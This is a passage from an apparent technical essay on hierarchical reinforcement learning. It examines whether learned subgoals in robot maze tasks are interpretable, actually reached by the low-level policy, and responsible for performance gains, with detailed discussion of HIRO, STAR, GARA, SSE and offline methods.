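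For each problem, Wang and colleagues show two subgoals on one example graph. In the social network, one subgoal targets well-connected hubs and the other a tight local community. In the routing problem, one targets scattered, high-profit stops and the other a dense cluster of less profitable ones. These are sensible and clearly different strategies. But the 32 subgoals form 496 pairs, and from one pair per problem a reader can't tell whether most differ this much or whether some subgoals do nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues also describe the drawings as the *ideal* actions of a specialised low-level policy, so it isn't certain that they recorded these actions in a real run.

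They conclude that the subgoals "can correspond" to interpretable plans but are still learned latent abstractions rather than a vocabulary that a person wrote to control the system. They list better interpretability as future work.

The same paper has a less visual test that covers all the subgoals. LMTA gives each subgoal a score that should be higher the longer the subgoal takes to carry out. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 states from unseen problems, ran every subgoal five times from each state, and compared the ranking by score with the ranking by measured duration. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.69 and 0.76. If there are no ties, the score puts 85 to 88% of the pairs in the right order. Training explicitly rewarded this ordering, so some agreement was likely, but the test could still have failed on new problems. The test supports a narrower claim than the drawings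 do, because two subgoals can take equally long and have different purposes.

### Hierarchy in research on explainable agents

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It classes hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", meaning that a person can explain a decision by looking at the policy itself. Of the 20 hierarchical works in this group, 12 aim at interpretability. Saulières notes that researchers originally developed hierarchical agents to improve performance and generalisation.

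In many of these works, people supply the meaning of the learned goals. Some methods label each skill with a symbol or a phrase in ordinary language, and others have a planner choose among symbolic actions that someone defined in advance. In one grid-world method, the agent selects a feature of the state as its subgoal, and a person then describes it. Rietz et al. (2023) show the user the agent's current subgoal together with a breakdown of the rewards behind its next action.

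In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to move a cube across a table. The high-level controller selects intermediate positions for the cube, which the paper shows as green dots. In the printed frames, the dot lies on the tabletop, about halfway between the cube and its destination, although nothing prevented the controller from placing it in the air or inside the table. Beyret and colleagues also put the start and the destination at opposite corners of the table and mapped how highly the controller valued each position as a subgoal. According to Saulières, this shows that the agent had learned a notion of distance by itself.

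A value map covers the whole table, so it is harder to cherry-pick than a few frames from the best policy. It could also have come out flat or patchy. But the training method favours nearby subgoals from the start, since the first ones are small random displacements from the cube's current position. The map also can't show whether the controller learned straight-line distance or travel distance, because the two are the same on an open table. The same kind of map for a U-shaped maze would distinguish them.

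The method also shows that an agent can succeed after missing a subgoal. In a harder task, a robot hand had to turn a block and failed to reach the first subgoal in time. It still got the block to the final orientation, because the attempt had already turned one side the right way. A viewer who took the subgoal as a prediction would have correctly expected the hand to succeed but been wrong about what would happen in the next few seconds.

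### What people do with subgoal explanations

The survey classifies hierarchical policies by their form, but finding out whether a subgoal helps anyone takes experiments with people. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) ran one with a cooking game in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. Players had to prepare several meals on time while a planning program recommended the next action. The researchers recruited 120 people online and excluded 15 who made no effort, leaving 105 in seven groups of 15.

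One group received no advice. The others received one of three kinds, from a program that was either always right or right about 85% of the time:

- an action alone, such as chopping the tomato;
- the action with every purpose it could serve, such as the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger;
- the action with its subgoal, such as chopping the tomato for the salad.

With the unreliable program, all three groups followed good advice about equally often. The group that saw subgoals was better at avoiding bad advice, and the difference was statistically significant in one of the two games. With the reliable program, players who saw subgoals delivered meals with less delay than those who saw the list of purposes or had no advice. Everyone then played a final game without help, and the two groups that had seen subgoals had the lowest delays. Das and colleagues report that users strongly preferred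 this kind of explanation.

These are effects on what people did, so they are more convincing than ratings alone. But subgoals were probably especially useful here because Das and colleagues created the bad advice by replacing the correct action with one needed for a later meal. An explanation that names the meal nearly points out the mistake, since a player can see that the salad is due first. If the program had chosen the right meal but the wrong way of cooking it, naming the meal would have helped much less.

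The subgoals were also the meals themselves, which the researchers had written into the planning problem. No agent had to learn them, and the players already understood them. The study therefore supports giving people accurate subgoals in familiar terms. A decoded image from Director or a coloured path from option-critic may be inaccurate or hard to interpret, so the study doesn't show whether either would have the same effect. The players also had to do the task themselves, rather than predict what an agent would do.

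In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021), participants rated explanations of how a robot would get from its current state to a target. The ratings suggested that a few subgoals work well for users who only need an outline, while those who want to understand the entire process should see all the steps. These ratings measure how much people like an explanation, and a user could be satisfied with a subgoal that the robot never pursues.

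Two studies of other kinds of explanation tested understanding more directly. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers explanations of how a situation could change without changing the agent's decision. Participants saw nine examples in a simple grid world, took a test, and then rated the explanations. The paper reports no significant difference between the three methods it compared. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants answered a series of prediction questions before rating their understanding, satisfaction and trust. One comparison group saw a heat map of how highly the agent valued each state, and another got the correct answers without an explanation.

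The same design would work for Director's goals. One group could see the decoded goal while another sees a goal from a different moment in the episode, and both would predict what the agent does in the next eight steps. If the groups did equally well, the pictures would be giving people a general idea of the task but little information about the agent's current aim.

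## Whether the lower levels pursue the goal they are given

A target count records only the high-level controller's choices. If STAR's Commander selects the bend in 50 of 100 decisions, the count for the bend is 50 whether the robot walks there every time or lies on its back in the starting corner. To find out whether the robot follows these choices, a researcher has to check where it went after each one.

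### Targets against arrivals

The *arrival rate* of a region is the share of attempts at it in which the agent gets there in the time allowed. Let T_j be the region selected at decision j, and let k be the number of steps between decisions. The arrival rate of region H is then

$$a(H)=\frac{\sum_j \mathbf 1[T_j=H \text{ and } s_{(j+1)k}\in H]}{\sum_j \mathbf 1[T_j=H]},$$

where the sums cover every decision in every episode. This version requires the robot to be in H when the time is up. A looser version counts any entry during the k steps, so it also credits a robot that runs through the bend and out the other side.

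A table of targets against outcomes contains more information than the rate alone. Suppose a researcher logs 100 decisions in a U-shaped maze:

| Target | Ends in first arm | Ends in bend | Ends in second arm | Arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arm | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Bend | 20 | 30 | 0 | 60% |
| Second arm | 4 | 12 | 24 | 60% |

The diagonal entries (9, 30 and 24) count the arrivals, and dividing each by its row total gives the arrival rate. The other entries show how the remaining attempts failed. When the robot misses the second arm, it usually gets as far as the bend, so it may only need more time. When it misses the bend, it is still in the first arm, perhaps stuck. The 90% rate for the first arm is less impressive if the robot was already there when the Commander selected that arm, so attempts that start inside the target should be counted separately.

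The robot might run the same route whatever its target, so a strong diagonal doesn't prove that it follows its targets. It is better to compare rows using only decisions made in the same place. If the robot follows its targets, it should reach the bend from the first arm more often when the bend is the target than when the first arm is. If the shares are equal, 60% is how often it reaches the bend whatever its target. But a trained Commander may nearly always select the same target from the same place, so the researcher may have to change the target deliberately to make the comparison.

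Zadem reports how often STAR solves each task but not how often the robot reaches the Commander's regions. The runs behind the visit maps would give only a rough estimate of that rate. They typically include three or four decisions per region, so a single different outcome would change a region's arrival rate by at least 25 percentage points.

### What STAR's Controller receives

STAR's Controller never receives the Commander's region G, only the point g that the Tutor picks. As Zadem defines them, the rewards of the Tutor and the Controller are

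$$r_{\text{Tutor}}=-\lVert s-\text{centre}(G)\rVert,\qquad r_{\text{Controller}}=-\lVert g-s\rVert .$$

Neither reward depends on whether the robot is inside the region. Suppose G is a stretch of corridor with x from 0 to 16 and y from 0 to 4, so its centre is (8, 2). The point (1, 2) is inside G but 7 units from the centre, while (8, −1) is outside G but 3 units from the centre, so the Tutor gets a higher reward when the robot is at (8, −1). If the Controller could reach either point in the time allowed, a well-trained Tutor would send the robot to the one outside.

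The centre may even be inside a wall. A region with x from −4 to 12 and y from 0 to 12 has its centre at (4, 6), inside the wall between the two arms of the Ant Maze. The robot can enter this region along the corridor, but the Tutor keeps directing it towards the centre, which it can't reach.

Zadem's proofs assume a different low-level reward, which is 1 inside the target region and 0 outside. That reward matches the reachability property exactly, but Zadem replaced it in practice because such a sparse reward is hard to learn from. The level that moves the robot therefore never receives information about the border between two regions, which is supposed to separate states that can reach a target from states that can't.

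Borders affect behaviour indirectly, since every cut gives the Tutor new centres to aim for. The reachability check also uses a model trained on where the robot went, so it accounts for the Controller heading for centres. So a border can describe what the robot does when aimed at a region, even though the robot has no information about the border while it moves.

### Subgoals rewritten after the fact

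The Tutor's subgoals raise another problem, because STAR changes some of them before learning from them. The method comes from HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues designed to reuse old experience (*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The low-level policy keeps changing during training, so a stored subgoal might now lead somewhere else, and the high-level controller would learn something false from the old record.

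HIRO deals with this by *relabelling*. It keeps the recorded movements and replaces the subgoal with one for which the current low-level policy would have acted in much the same way. If a_i is the recorded action at step i and μ the current low-level policy, HIRO looks for the subgoal that minimises

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i-\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2,$$

where g̃_i is the displacement that the candidate subgoal still requires at step i. HIRO tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the robot's actual displacement, and eight random ones centred on the actual displacement. Nine of the ten are therefore based on where the robot went.

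For example, suppose the high-level controller gave a robot the subgoal of moving 10 units to the right, and the robot applied an average force of 0.4 and moved 3 units. The current low-level policy applies a force equal to a tenth of the distance requested, so it would apply 1.0 for the original subgoal, 0.3 for a subgoal of 3 units and 0.4 for one of 4 units. If 4 is among the candidates, HIRO chooses it because it matches the force the robot applied. (HIRO compares the actions at every step; this example uses only their average.) The robot missed its original subgoal by 7 units but the new one by only 1.

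Arrival rates calculated from relabelled data will tend to be too high, because the labels are partly fitted to the behaviour. STAR relabels only the Tutor's points, so target counts for the Commander's regions are not affected. But anyone studying the Tutor's choices should record them as it makes them.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, examined 16 trained agents that used a correction of this kind and found that only 27.9% of the relevant training examples kept the subgoal that the high-level controller had chosen. The rest updated the value of some other subgoal, so the original choice got no direct feedback. Their agents relabel the remainder of an attempt from each of its steps, so the figure for HIRO could be different.

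Relabelling can also hurt performance. In one goal-reaching task, Liu and Jing raised their agent's success rate from 32% to 96% by switching relabelling off. In two harder tasks with a four-legged robot, it helped or hurt depending on how much weight they gave the relabelled examples.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) relabels more drastically, replacing the subgoal with the state the agent reached, so every relabelled attempt counts as an arrival. Relabelling alone encourages the upper level to propose subgoals that only a better lower level could reach, so the algorithm also tests some subgoals as originally proposed. During a test, the lower level follows its current policy without the random actions it normally uses to explore. These tests are a good model for measuring arrival because a miss can't be due to exploration noise.

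*State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2022) uses relabelled subgoals as examples for the high-level controller. In its algorithm, SAGA, a second network learns to distinguish relabelled subgoals from newly proposed ones, and the high-level controller learns to propose subgoals that this network can't distinguish from the relabelled ones. This encourages subgoals that the current low-level policy can reach. If the arrival rate rises as a result, the robot may not have become better at pursuing subgoals, because the subgoals have moved closer to what it already does.

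### Subgoals that work without being reached

A low arrival rate can also be misleading, because a subgoal can guide the robot without being reachable. HIRO's subgoals are displacements, such as "10 units to the right", and the low-level reward is the negative distance to the resulting point. Suppose the robot can move only 3 units in the time allowed. If the subgoal is 10 units to the right, moving one unit to the right raises the reward by 1, while moving one unit sideways lowers it by 0.05. If the subgoal is 100 units to the right, the changes are 1 and 0.005. The robot can reach neither subgoal, but both make it move right.

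*Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls subgoals of this type "directional". A distant one may even be useful, since it gives the robot no reason to slow down early. The visit map will then show where the Commander points the robot, and the robot may never enter the coloured region.

This works less well around corners. In the Ant Maze, a robot at (8, 0) in the first arm is 16 units from (8, 16) in the second arm, with a wall in between. To get there, it first has to go to the bend at (16, 0), which is 17.9 units from the target. A reward based on straight-line distance discourages this move and encourages the robot to move towards the wall. A low-level policy that has only practised on nearby subgoals may also behave erratically when it receives a distant one.

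Some researchers therefore measure progress as well as arrival. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024) compares the robot's final distance from the subgoal with its initial distance. A robot that starts 10 units away and ends 3 away has 30% of the distance left, so it scores better than one that goes from 5 units to 2 and has 40% left. In an arrival test with a tolerance of 2.5 units, only the second robot would pass. However, the progress score has the same weakness at corners, where the trip to the bend would score worse than standing still.

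Another measure is the average distance between the subgoals set and the states reached, which *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024) uses as evidence that its high-level controller proposes feasible subgoals. A controller could get a perfect score by always choosing the robot's current position, so this measure, like an arrival rate, is only informative alongside the distance the robot had to travel.

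### Ending the episode when the robot misses

In Strict Subgoal Execution (SSE), Hwang and colleagues make reaching the subgoal part of the learning rule. In most hierarchical agents, the high-level controller picks a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, even if the robot is still far from the old one. The robot may have hit a wall, fallen over or run out of time, so the same choice of subgoal can lead to many different states, which makes its value hard to learn. Some earlier methods penalise distant subgoals, but the penalty can outweigh the rewards when these are rare. It also favours nearby subgoals, so the controller has to make more decisions before the robot reaches the exit.

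SSE removes the fixed limit on steps. Once the high-level controller chooses a subgoal, a shortest-path planner finds a route to it through a grid of landmarks, and the low-level controller follows the landmarks one by one. In the ant mazes, the robot must come within 0.5 units of the subgoal. If it does, the high-level controller picks the next one. If it doesn't, the episode ends and the high-level controller records a reward of zero for that choice.

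This rule trains the high-level controller to avoid unreliable subgoals, but it can't ensure that the robot reaches them. An episode continues only after a success, so an arrival rate computed only from subgoals that preceded another decision would always be 100%. The rate has to include the attempts that ended an episode. SSE also relabels failures in which the robot reached a landmark on the way, by storing an extra record with the last landmark reached as the subgoal.

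SSE's visit counts differ from the occupancy counts in most maps. For each grid cell, Hwang and colleagues count the *episodes* in which the robot entered the cell, so a robot that gets stuck for 200 steps adds only 1. They also count the episodes that ended in the cell while the robot was trying to reach a subgoal elsewhere. Dividing the second count by the first gives the cell's failure ratio, and the planner multiplies the length of any path segment leading into the cell by

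$$\max(1,\;c\times\text{failure ratio}).$$

The constant c is 5 in most mazes. If the robot visits a cell in 50 episodes and 30 of them end there in failure, the ratio is 0.6 and the planner treats the segment as three times its real length. A ratio below 0.2 has no effect. In the paper's drawing of a maze with a bottleneck, cells turn red above a ratio of 0.05, so some red cells may not have influenced the route.

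A variant without a grid trains a network to predict failure at each landmark. The network is trained on data in which every landmark on a failed trajectory is labeled a failure, including those the robot passed without difficulty, so a landmark at the starting point would get roughly the agent's overall failure rate, however easy it is to leave. The grid counts locate trouble better because they record where the robot stopped.

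The maps of the U-shaped maze show the first subgoal of each episode together with the robot's path, so a reader can see whether the path leads to the subgoal. After 10,000 steps, most of the maze is unexplored, and the subgoals are scattered over it, some in places the robot can't reach. By 150,000 steps, the robot covers much more of the maze. By 500,000, it reaches the exit consistently, and the high-level controller no longer sets subgoals in unreachable areas.

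By then, the high-level controller can select the exit itself as its first subgoal. The robot follows this instruction, but the planner, rather than the instruction, now divides the task into parts, using landmarks that Hwang and colleagues placed at regular intervals. A high rate of arrival at subgoals in this maze is therefore good evidence that the planner and the low-level controller work, but almost no evidence of a learned decomposition.

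A larger maze is more informative. The robot has to collect two keys in order and then go to the exit. After about 1 million steps, it reaches the first key with one high-level decision. After about 1.5 million, it collects both keys with two decisions, and after about 3 million, it completes the task with three. These subgoals correspond to the parts of the task. The high-level controller had to discover them, although the environment's reward for each key helped.

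Hwang and colleagues compared SSE with seven earlier methods, including HIRO, on nine tasks and found that it performed best overall. They plot success rates for whole tasks but do not report arrival rates for any method. The closest figures they give are how many episodes three methods needed to reach 60% success. In a maze with a bottleneck, SSE needed 432, compared with 425 for BEAG, which plans over a grid without a high-level controller, and 726 for NGTE, which has one. In a maze with one key, SSE needed 1,658, and the other two never reached 60%.

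Task success can't be used to measure whether the robot reaches its subgoals, partly because the two have different thresholds. In the ant mazes, the robot solves the task by coming within 5 units of the exit, which is ten times the tolerance for subgoals. Tests showed stable performance over a fairly wide range of subgoal tolerances, but a tolerance of 0.1 made the longer tasks harder to learn because the robot had to be so precise.

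A version of SSE that returned to a fixed number of steps per subgoal failed to learn the task with two keys. This suggests that the rule matters, but the change removed both the extra time and the penalty for missing, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Which level is at fault

When an agent seldom reaches its subgoals, either the high-level policy is choosing badly or the low-level policy can't follow good choices. Some recent experiments separate these causes by giving a trained low-level policy subgoals that are known to be good. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with HIQL, a two-level agent that learns from recorded data. An oracle gave the unchanged low-level policy optimal subgoals a short distance ahead. The agent then did well on long tasks it had previously failed, so most of the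 trouble came from the high-level policy.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) found something similar in an agent that plans with a learned world model. In a task where the agent pushes a block into position, it succeeded 73.3% of the time when its subgoals were later states from a recorded trajectory. The paper concludes that poor subgoals were the main cause of failure in normal operation. The planner had learned to exploit its objective by choosing plans that looked good at the final step but gave the low-level controller little useful guidance on the way. The low-level controller also causes some failures, since the agent failed about a quarter of the time even with good subgoals.

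Whether a low-level policy reaches its subgoal also depends on how the subgoal is encoded. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) tested low-level policies on nearby subgoals taken from optimal routes. A policy given subgoals in a representation learned from the value function, which captured how far apart states were in time, succeeded much less often than one whose representation was meant to preserve the information needed to choose actions. A latent subgoal can therefore identify a sensible place but lack the information the low-level policy needs to get there.

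*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent misses before the robot moves. It replaces a distant goal with nearer and nearer ones until it estimates that the low-level policy can reach one. Another network then translates this target into a command for the low-level policy. Much like STAR's Controller, the low-level policy never receives the target itself. If the robot misses, the estimate of what it could reach may have been wrong, or the command may have represented the target poorly.

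Some agents are trained to reach their subgoals only part of the time. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains subgoals that build on one another and requires a success rate of only 50% for each. With a lower threshold, later subgoals would depend on earlier ones that the agent usually fails to reach, while a higher threshold could delay training on difficult subgoals. If successes are independent, an agent at 50% will complete two subgoals in a row only a quarter of the time. A map of its targets at that stage would mostly show places it was still learning to reach.

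## Comparisons that test whether the decomposition matters to performance

An agent can reach every subgoal it sets and still do no better than an agent without subgoals. Researchers test whether a decomposition helps by training one agent with it and another without it or with a different version, then comparing how quickly and how often each solves the task.

A gap in these scores shows that the decomposition affected learning. It is much weaker evidence about how the trained agent works, since subgoals can help an agent explore early in training even if it ignores them later. Equal scores also leave open whether the agent uses its subgoals. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) describes H2O2, an agent that learned to use its own options in visually complex tasks. Its performance was competitive with that of a leading agent without a hierarchy, so the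 score alone could not have shown that H2O2 was using its options.

### Why hierarchy worked in 2019

By 2019, hierarchical agents could solve several robot tasks on which "flat" agents, those with a single policy, made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues wanted to know which of the usual explanations for this advantage was right. They used four tasks with the simulated four-legged robot. In AntMaze it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor, in AntPush it has to shove a block to the right to clear its way, and in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze it has to push a small block to a target. They trained three agents for 10 million steps each: HIRO, a variant of HIRO with a different relabelling method, and an agent with options. HIRO had the highest success rates, averaged over five random seeds.

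The explanations differ on whether hierarchy helps an agent learn from its experience or collect better experience, and on whether the help comes from how long high-level decisions last or from what they refer to.

| | Helps training | Helps exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions last several steps | H1: episodes contain fewer decisions, so the effect of a reward spreads back faster | H2: random choices persist, so the robot gets further |
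| Decisions refer to places, not joint torques | H3: the value of going to a place is easier to learn | H4: trying random places is more useful than trying random torques |

A random walk shows why H2 is plausible. If a robot moves one unit left or right at random on each of 500 steps, it typically ends up about √500, or 22 units, from where it began. If it picks a random direction only every 10 steps and keeps moving that way in between, it typically ends up about 10 × √50, or 71 units, away.

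HIRO's subgoals normally last 10 steps, both while the agent collects experience and in the examples that train the high-level controller. Nachum and colleagues varied the two lengths separately. In training, subgoals longer than one step were crucial in AntMaze and AntPush, but lengthening them further did not consistently help. In exploration, longer subgoals tended to help in the three tasks with blocks and made no difference in AntMaze. The robot often made some progress even when its subgoals changed at every step, so subgoal length couldn't account for the whole gap.

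To separate training from exploration, they trained a second agent alongside HIRO. This *shadow agent* had a single policy that chose joint torques directly. Its training data was 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's, a ratio they chose by tuning, so it could learn from good exploration without having to explore well itself. Under H3, places are easier to learn about than torques, so the shadow agent should have performed worse than HIRO.

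It was competitive with HIRO in three tasks and did slightly worse in AntMaze, provided that it used *multi-step rewards*. A flat agent normally updates its estimate for an action from one reward and its estimate for the next state. With multi-step rewards, it adds up c rewards first and moves its estimate towards

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c-1}R_{t+i}+\gamma\,Q\bigl(s_{t+c},\pi(s_{t+c})\bigr).$$

Setting c to 3 worked best. Multi-step rewards alone weren't enough, since a flat agent that had them but learned only from its own experience made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues concluded that semantically meaningful actions have a negligible effect on training, and that long decisions help training only because they come with multi-step rewards.

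They then tried to get the exploration without the hierarchy. *Explore & Exploit* trains two flat agents, one to earn the task's reward and one to reach x-y goals. Every few steps, the goal-reaching agent is given control with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. A random process chooses the goals instead of a learned controller. *Switching Ensemble* uses no goals. It trains five flat agents to earn the task's reward and randomly picks which one acts every few steps.

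Explore & Exploit performed about as well as the hierarchical agent, HIRO, in every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did so in every task except AntPush. So in each of the four tasks, at least one method without a hierarchy performed about as well as HIRO. Both methods usually did better when an agent kept control for several steps.

Explore & Exploit is the more interesting of the two for reading subgoals from a map. A map of its goals would show a random scatter with no plan for getting round the bend, yet it learned AntMaze about as well as HIRO. Heading for places and sticking with each one for a while seems to have been enough. HIRO may have chosen its subgoals sensibly, but an agent didn't need that skill in three of the four tasks.

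The success of the flat agents shows that the task doesn't require subgoals. HIRO's trained robot may well have depended on them at every step, though, because its low-level controller earned reward only for approaching them.

One part of the hierarchical design, the use of separate networks for the different policies, helped in a way that exploration doesn't obviously explain. When Nachum and colleagues merged these networks into one with several outputs, HIRO and both alternatives performed worse, especially HIRO and Explore & Exploit.

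The study also had limits, most of which Nachum and colleagues acknowledge. They fixed the goals to x-y coordinates, so they didn't test agents that have to learn what a subgoal is. They examined only a few designs, all with subgoals of fixed length, and didn't test transfer to new tasks. They also used only five seeds, so "similar performance" is imprecise. If success rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 13 points, and a real gap of 15 points could easily go unnoticed.

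According to Nachum and colleagues, Jong, Hester and Stone had already identified exploration as a key benefit of options in a 2008 study of small grid worlds, though the options had to be specially designed to provide it. Most of the remaining benefit came from experience replay, the reuse of stored experience, which worked equally well without a hierarchy.

### Agents that can't explore

*Offline* reinforcement learning can test whether hierarchy helps only with exploration, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't explore. Zhou and Kao (2025) question the 2019 explanation in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* because hierarchical agents do very well in this setting. In a large maze with the four-legged robot, the two-level agent HIQL succeeded in 90% of trials, while a flat agent with a similar value function succeeded in 16%. HIQL doesn't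 use multi-step rewards to train its value function either.

Zhou and Kao trace the gap to two difficulties with distant goals. First, discounting makes all actions look nearly equal when the goal is far away. Suppose the agent earns 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99. If the goal is 300 steps away, arriving one step later lowers the value by only 0.0005, which an estimation error can easily hide. If a subgoal is 10 steps away, the same delay lowers the value by 0.009, about 18 times as much. Second, a recorded action is more likely to be a good way to reach somewhere nearby than to reach a particular distant place.

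To see how much the discounting problem explained, they trained a flat policy by scoring each action on its progress towards a nearby subgoal. The policy's success rate was 55%, well above 16% but far below HIQL's.

SAW uses subgoals only during training. It trains a low-level policy on nearby subgoals, then trains a single flat policy to imitate it, giving more weight to subgoals that bring the agent closer to the final goal. The finished agent receives the final goal but no subgoals. SAW had a higher average success rate than HIQL on 14 of 20 datasets, and HIQL led by at most 3 percentage points on the other six. In the largest maze for a humanoid robot, SAW succeeded in 35% of trials and HIQL in 12%.

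In SAW, the decomposition matters to learning but is absent from the trained agent, so there are no subgoals to log and map.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found a task where a hierarchical policy seems harder to do without. They generated up to a billion steps of recorded experience for each of four difficult robot tasks. None of the standard flat methods they tested could solve all four, and enlarging the network to 591 million parameters wasn't enough to master them. Multi-step rewards helped a flat agent on many tasks, as they had for the shadow agent in 2019. Splitting the policy into two levels also helped, but on a different set of tasks. On the hardest task, where a robot arm has to move several cubes in turn, it was difficult to get any success without the split.

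The split helped even agents that only imitated the recordings, so exploration can't be the reason. Park and colleagues suggest that the right next action depends on a distant goal in a very complicated way, and that two simpler relationships are easier to learn. This is a training benefit, which the 2019 study had found negligible in shorter tasks. It remains an open question whether a flat policy trained the way SAW is could solve the cube task. SAW scored only 4% on a version with three cubes, though it was trained on a much smaller dataset.

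In both HIQL and SHARSA, the method Park and colleagues propose, the training subgoals are states a fixed number of steps further along a recorded trajectory. They needn't be doorways, bends or other places a person would pick out. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from having a goal nearby, and they are little evidence for any particular way of dividing up the task. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shorter horizons can make it impossible to identify the best policy from the data.

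*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is closer in design to the shadow experiment. It compares hierarchical and flat learners trained on data from either a flat policy or the full hierarchy. The hierarchical learners generally outperformed the flat ones, though the effect seemed to shrink with each additional level. The paper attributes the benefit partly to how a hierarchy updates its estimates and partly to the structure itself.

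Other work supports the 2019 view that good exploration doesn't need a hierarchy. The agent in *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) is given one observation of the goal and no rewards or subgoals. In a task where a robot arm has to move a block to another bin, it learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and later to pick it up, all before it had completed the task. A person could easily describe these stages as subgoals, although the agent had none. According to the paper, nobody clearly understands why the method explores so well.

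How much hierarchy helps may also depend on the difficulty of the maze. Johnson and Weitzenfeld compared option-critic with PPO, a flat algorithm. In a room with several small obstacles, learning time did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). With one large obstacle, option-critic learned faster, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). The two algorithms differ in more than hierarchy, and in another of their mazes option-critic learned fastest when its options lasted a single step, so the advantage may have little to do with subgoals.

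### GARA against hand-drawn regions and raw states

To learn whether the choice of regions matters, researchers have to compare hierarchical agents with different goal spaces, because comparisons with flat agents can only show whether subgoals help. Zadem and colleagues compared GARA with four other hierarchical agents in the U-shaped maze, with 20 runs per agent. One of the four chose among regions that the researchers had drawn by hand. The other three chose raw states as subgoals: a basic agent, one with a memory of earlier steps, and an implementation of HIRO.

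GARA's success rate approached that of the agent with hand-drawn regions. It also began to rise earlier, which Zadem and colleagues attribute to the other agent having more regions to explore at first. None of the agents with raw states learned the task in the time allowed.

The agents with raw states may have failed because they lacked GARA's particular regions, or because they lacked a short list of subgoals of any kind. GARA chooses from a short list of regions and keeps a table of their values, while the agents with raw states need a neural network to pick a point in a four-dimensional space, so any short list might have been enough. The agent with hand-drawn regions is a better comparison because it learns in the same way as GARA and differs only in its regions. GARA's learned regions came close to the hand-drawn ones but did not give a higher success rate.

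A useful additional comparison would be between GARA and an agent whose partition has the same number of regions but arbitrary borders. If GARA performed better, the reachability analysis would explain the difference. If the two performed equally well, the placement of the borders would matter little to performance, even if they looked sensible on the map.

GARA's success in the maze also doesn't guarantee that its low-level controller follows its targets, because part of the controller's reward comes from reaching the exit.

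### What a partition carries over to a new maze

Reusing the finished partition in the swapped, four-room and N-shaped mazes was a harder test than succeeding in the original maze, because the partition had to help an agent that hadn't produced it. The partition helped in all three mazes. It brought GARA close to an agent with new hand-drawn regions in the four-room maze, and GARA did better than such an agent in the N-shaped maze.

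HIRO gained nothing from transfer in the four-room maze, but HIRO and GARA transferred different things. HIRO kept the weights of its high-level networks, which had learned which subgoals to set on the old route. GARA kept only the regions, and the new agent had to learn which of them to target. HIRO's failure may therefore show only that subgoals learned on the old route don't suit a new maze.

The swapped maze gives the clearest evidence. GARA made no new cuts there, so the head start must have come from the old borders. The new agent also had to travel in the opposite direction, so the borders probably captured something about the maze's layout and not just how the first agent moved through it.

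Zadem and colleagues give a simpler reason for the head start. They say that an agent starting from scratch has to find its regions before it can train its low-level policies on them. That reason would apply to many partitions of about the right size, including an arbitrary one, so the control with arbitrary borders would be useful here too.

In the N-shaped maze, GARA could keep dividing the middle section until the pieces suited its low-level controller, while the hand-drawn regions stayed fixed. GARA outperformed the hand-drawn regions, which is good evidence that adapting regions during training helps. It doesn't show that the regions from the U-shaped maze were initially better than the hand-drawn ones.

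The partition also took 30,000 steps to learn in the run that Zadem and colleagues illustrate. Klissarov and colleagues want later benefits to make up for the effort of discovery. By that standard, reusing the partition once in the swapped maze might not be enough, since both agents ended up at about the same level, but reusing it several times could be.

Transfer is thus reasonable evidence that GARA's partition contains reusable information, probably about the layout of rooms and walls. But a floor plan would also contain such information, so transfer doesn't show that an agent moves as it does because of the region it is aiming for.

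### STAR against four other hierarchical agents

Zadem compared STAR with GARA, HIRO, HRAC and LESSON on the three Ant tasks, with 10 runs per algorithm. HRAC has the same two levels as HIRO and also learns which points are within k steps of each other, so it can choose reachable subgoals. LESSON learns a latent goal space from features of the state that change slowly. STAR reached a higher success rate than the other four, in fewer steps.

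More methods failed in the tasks where more variables matter. The exception is GARA, which has no Tutor and failed even in the Ant Maze, where x and y are enough. HRAC failed in Ant Fall, where height matters too, and in Ant Maze Cam, which also requires the three orientation angles. LESSON failed to learn a good goal space in Ant Maze Cam. A robot can turn its body within a few steps, so orientation isn't a slow feature, and LESSON may have discarded it even though it opens the passage.

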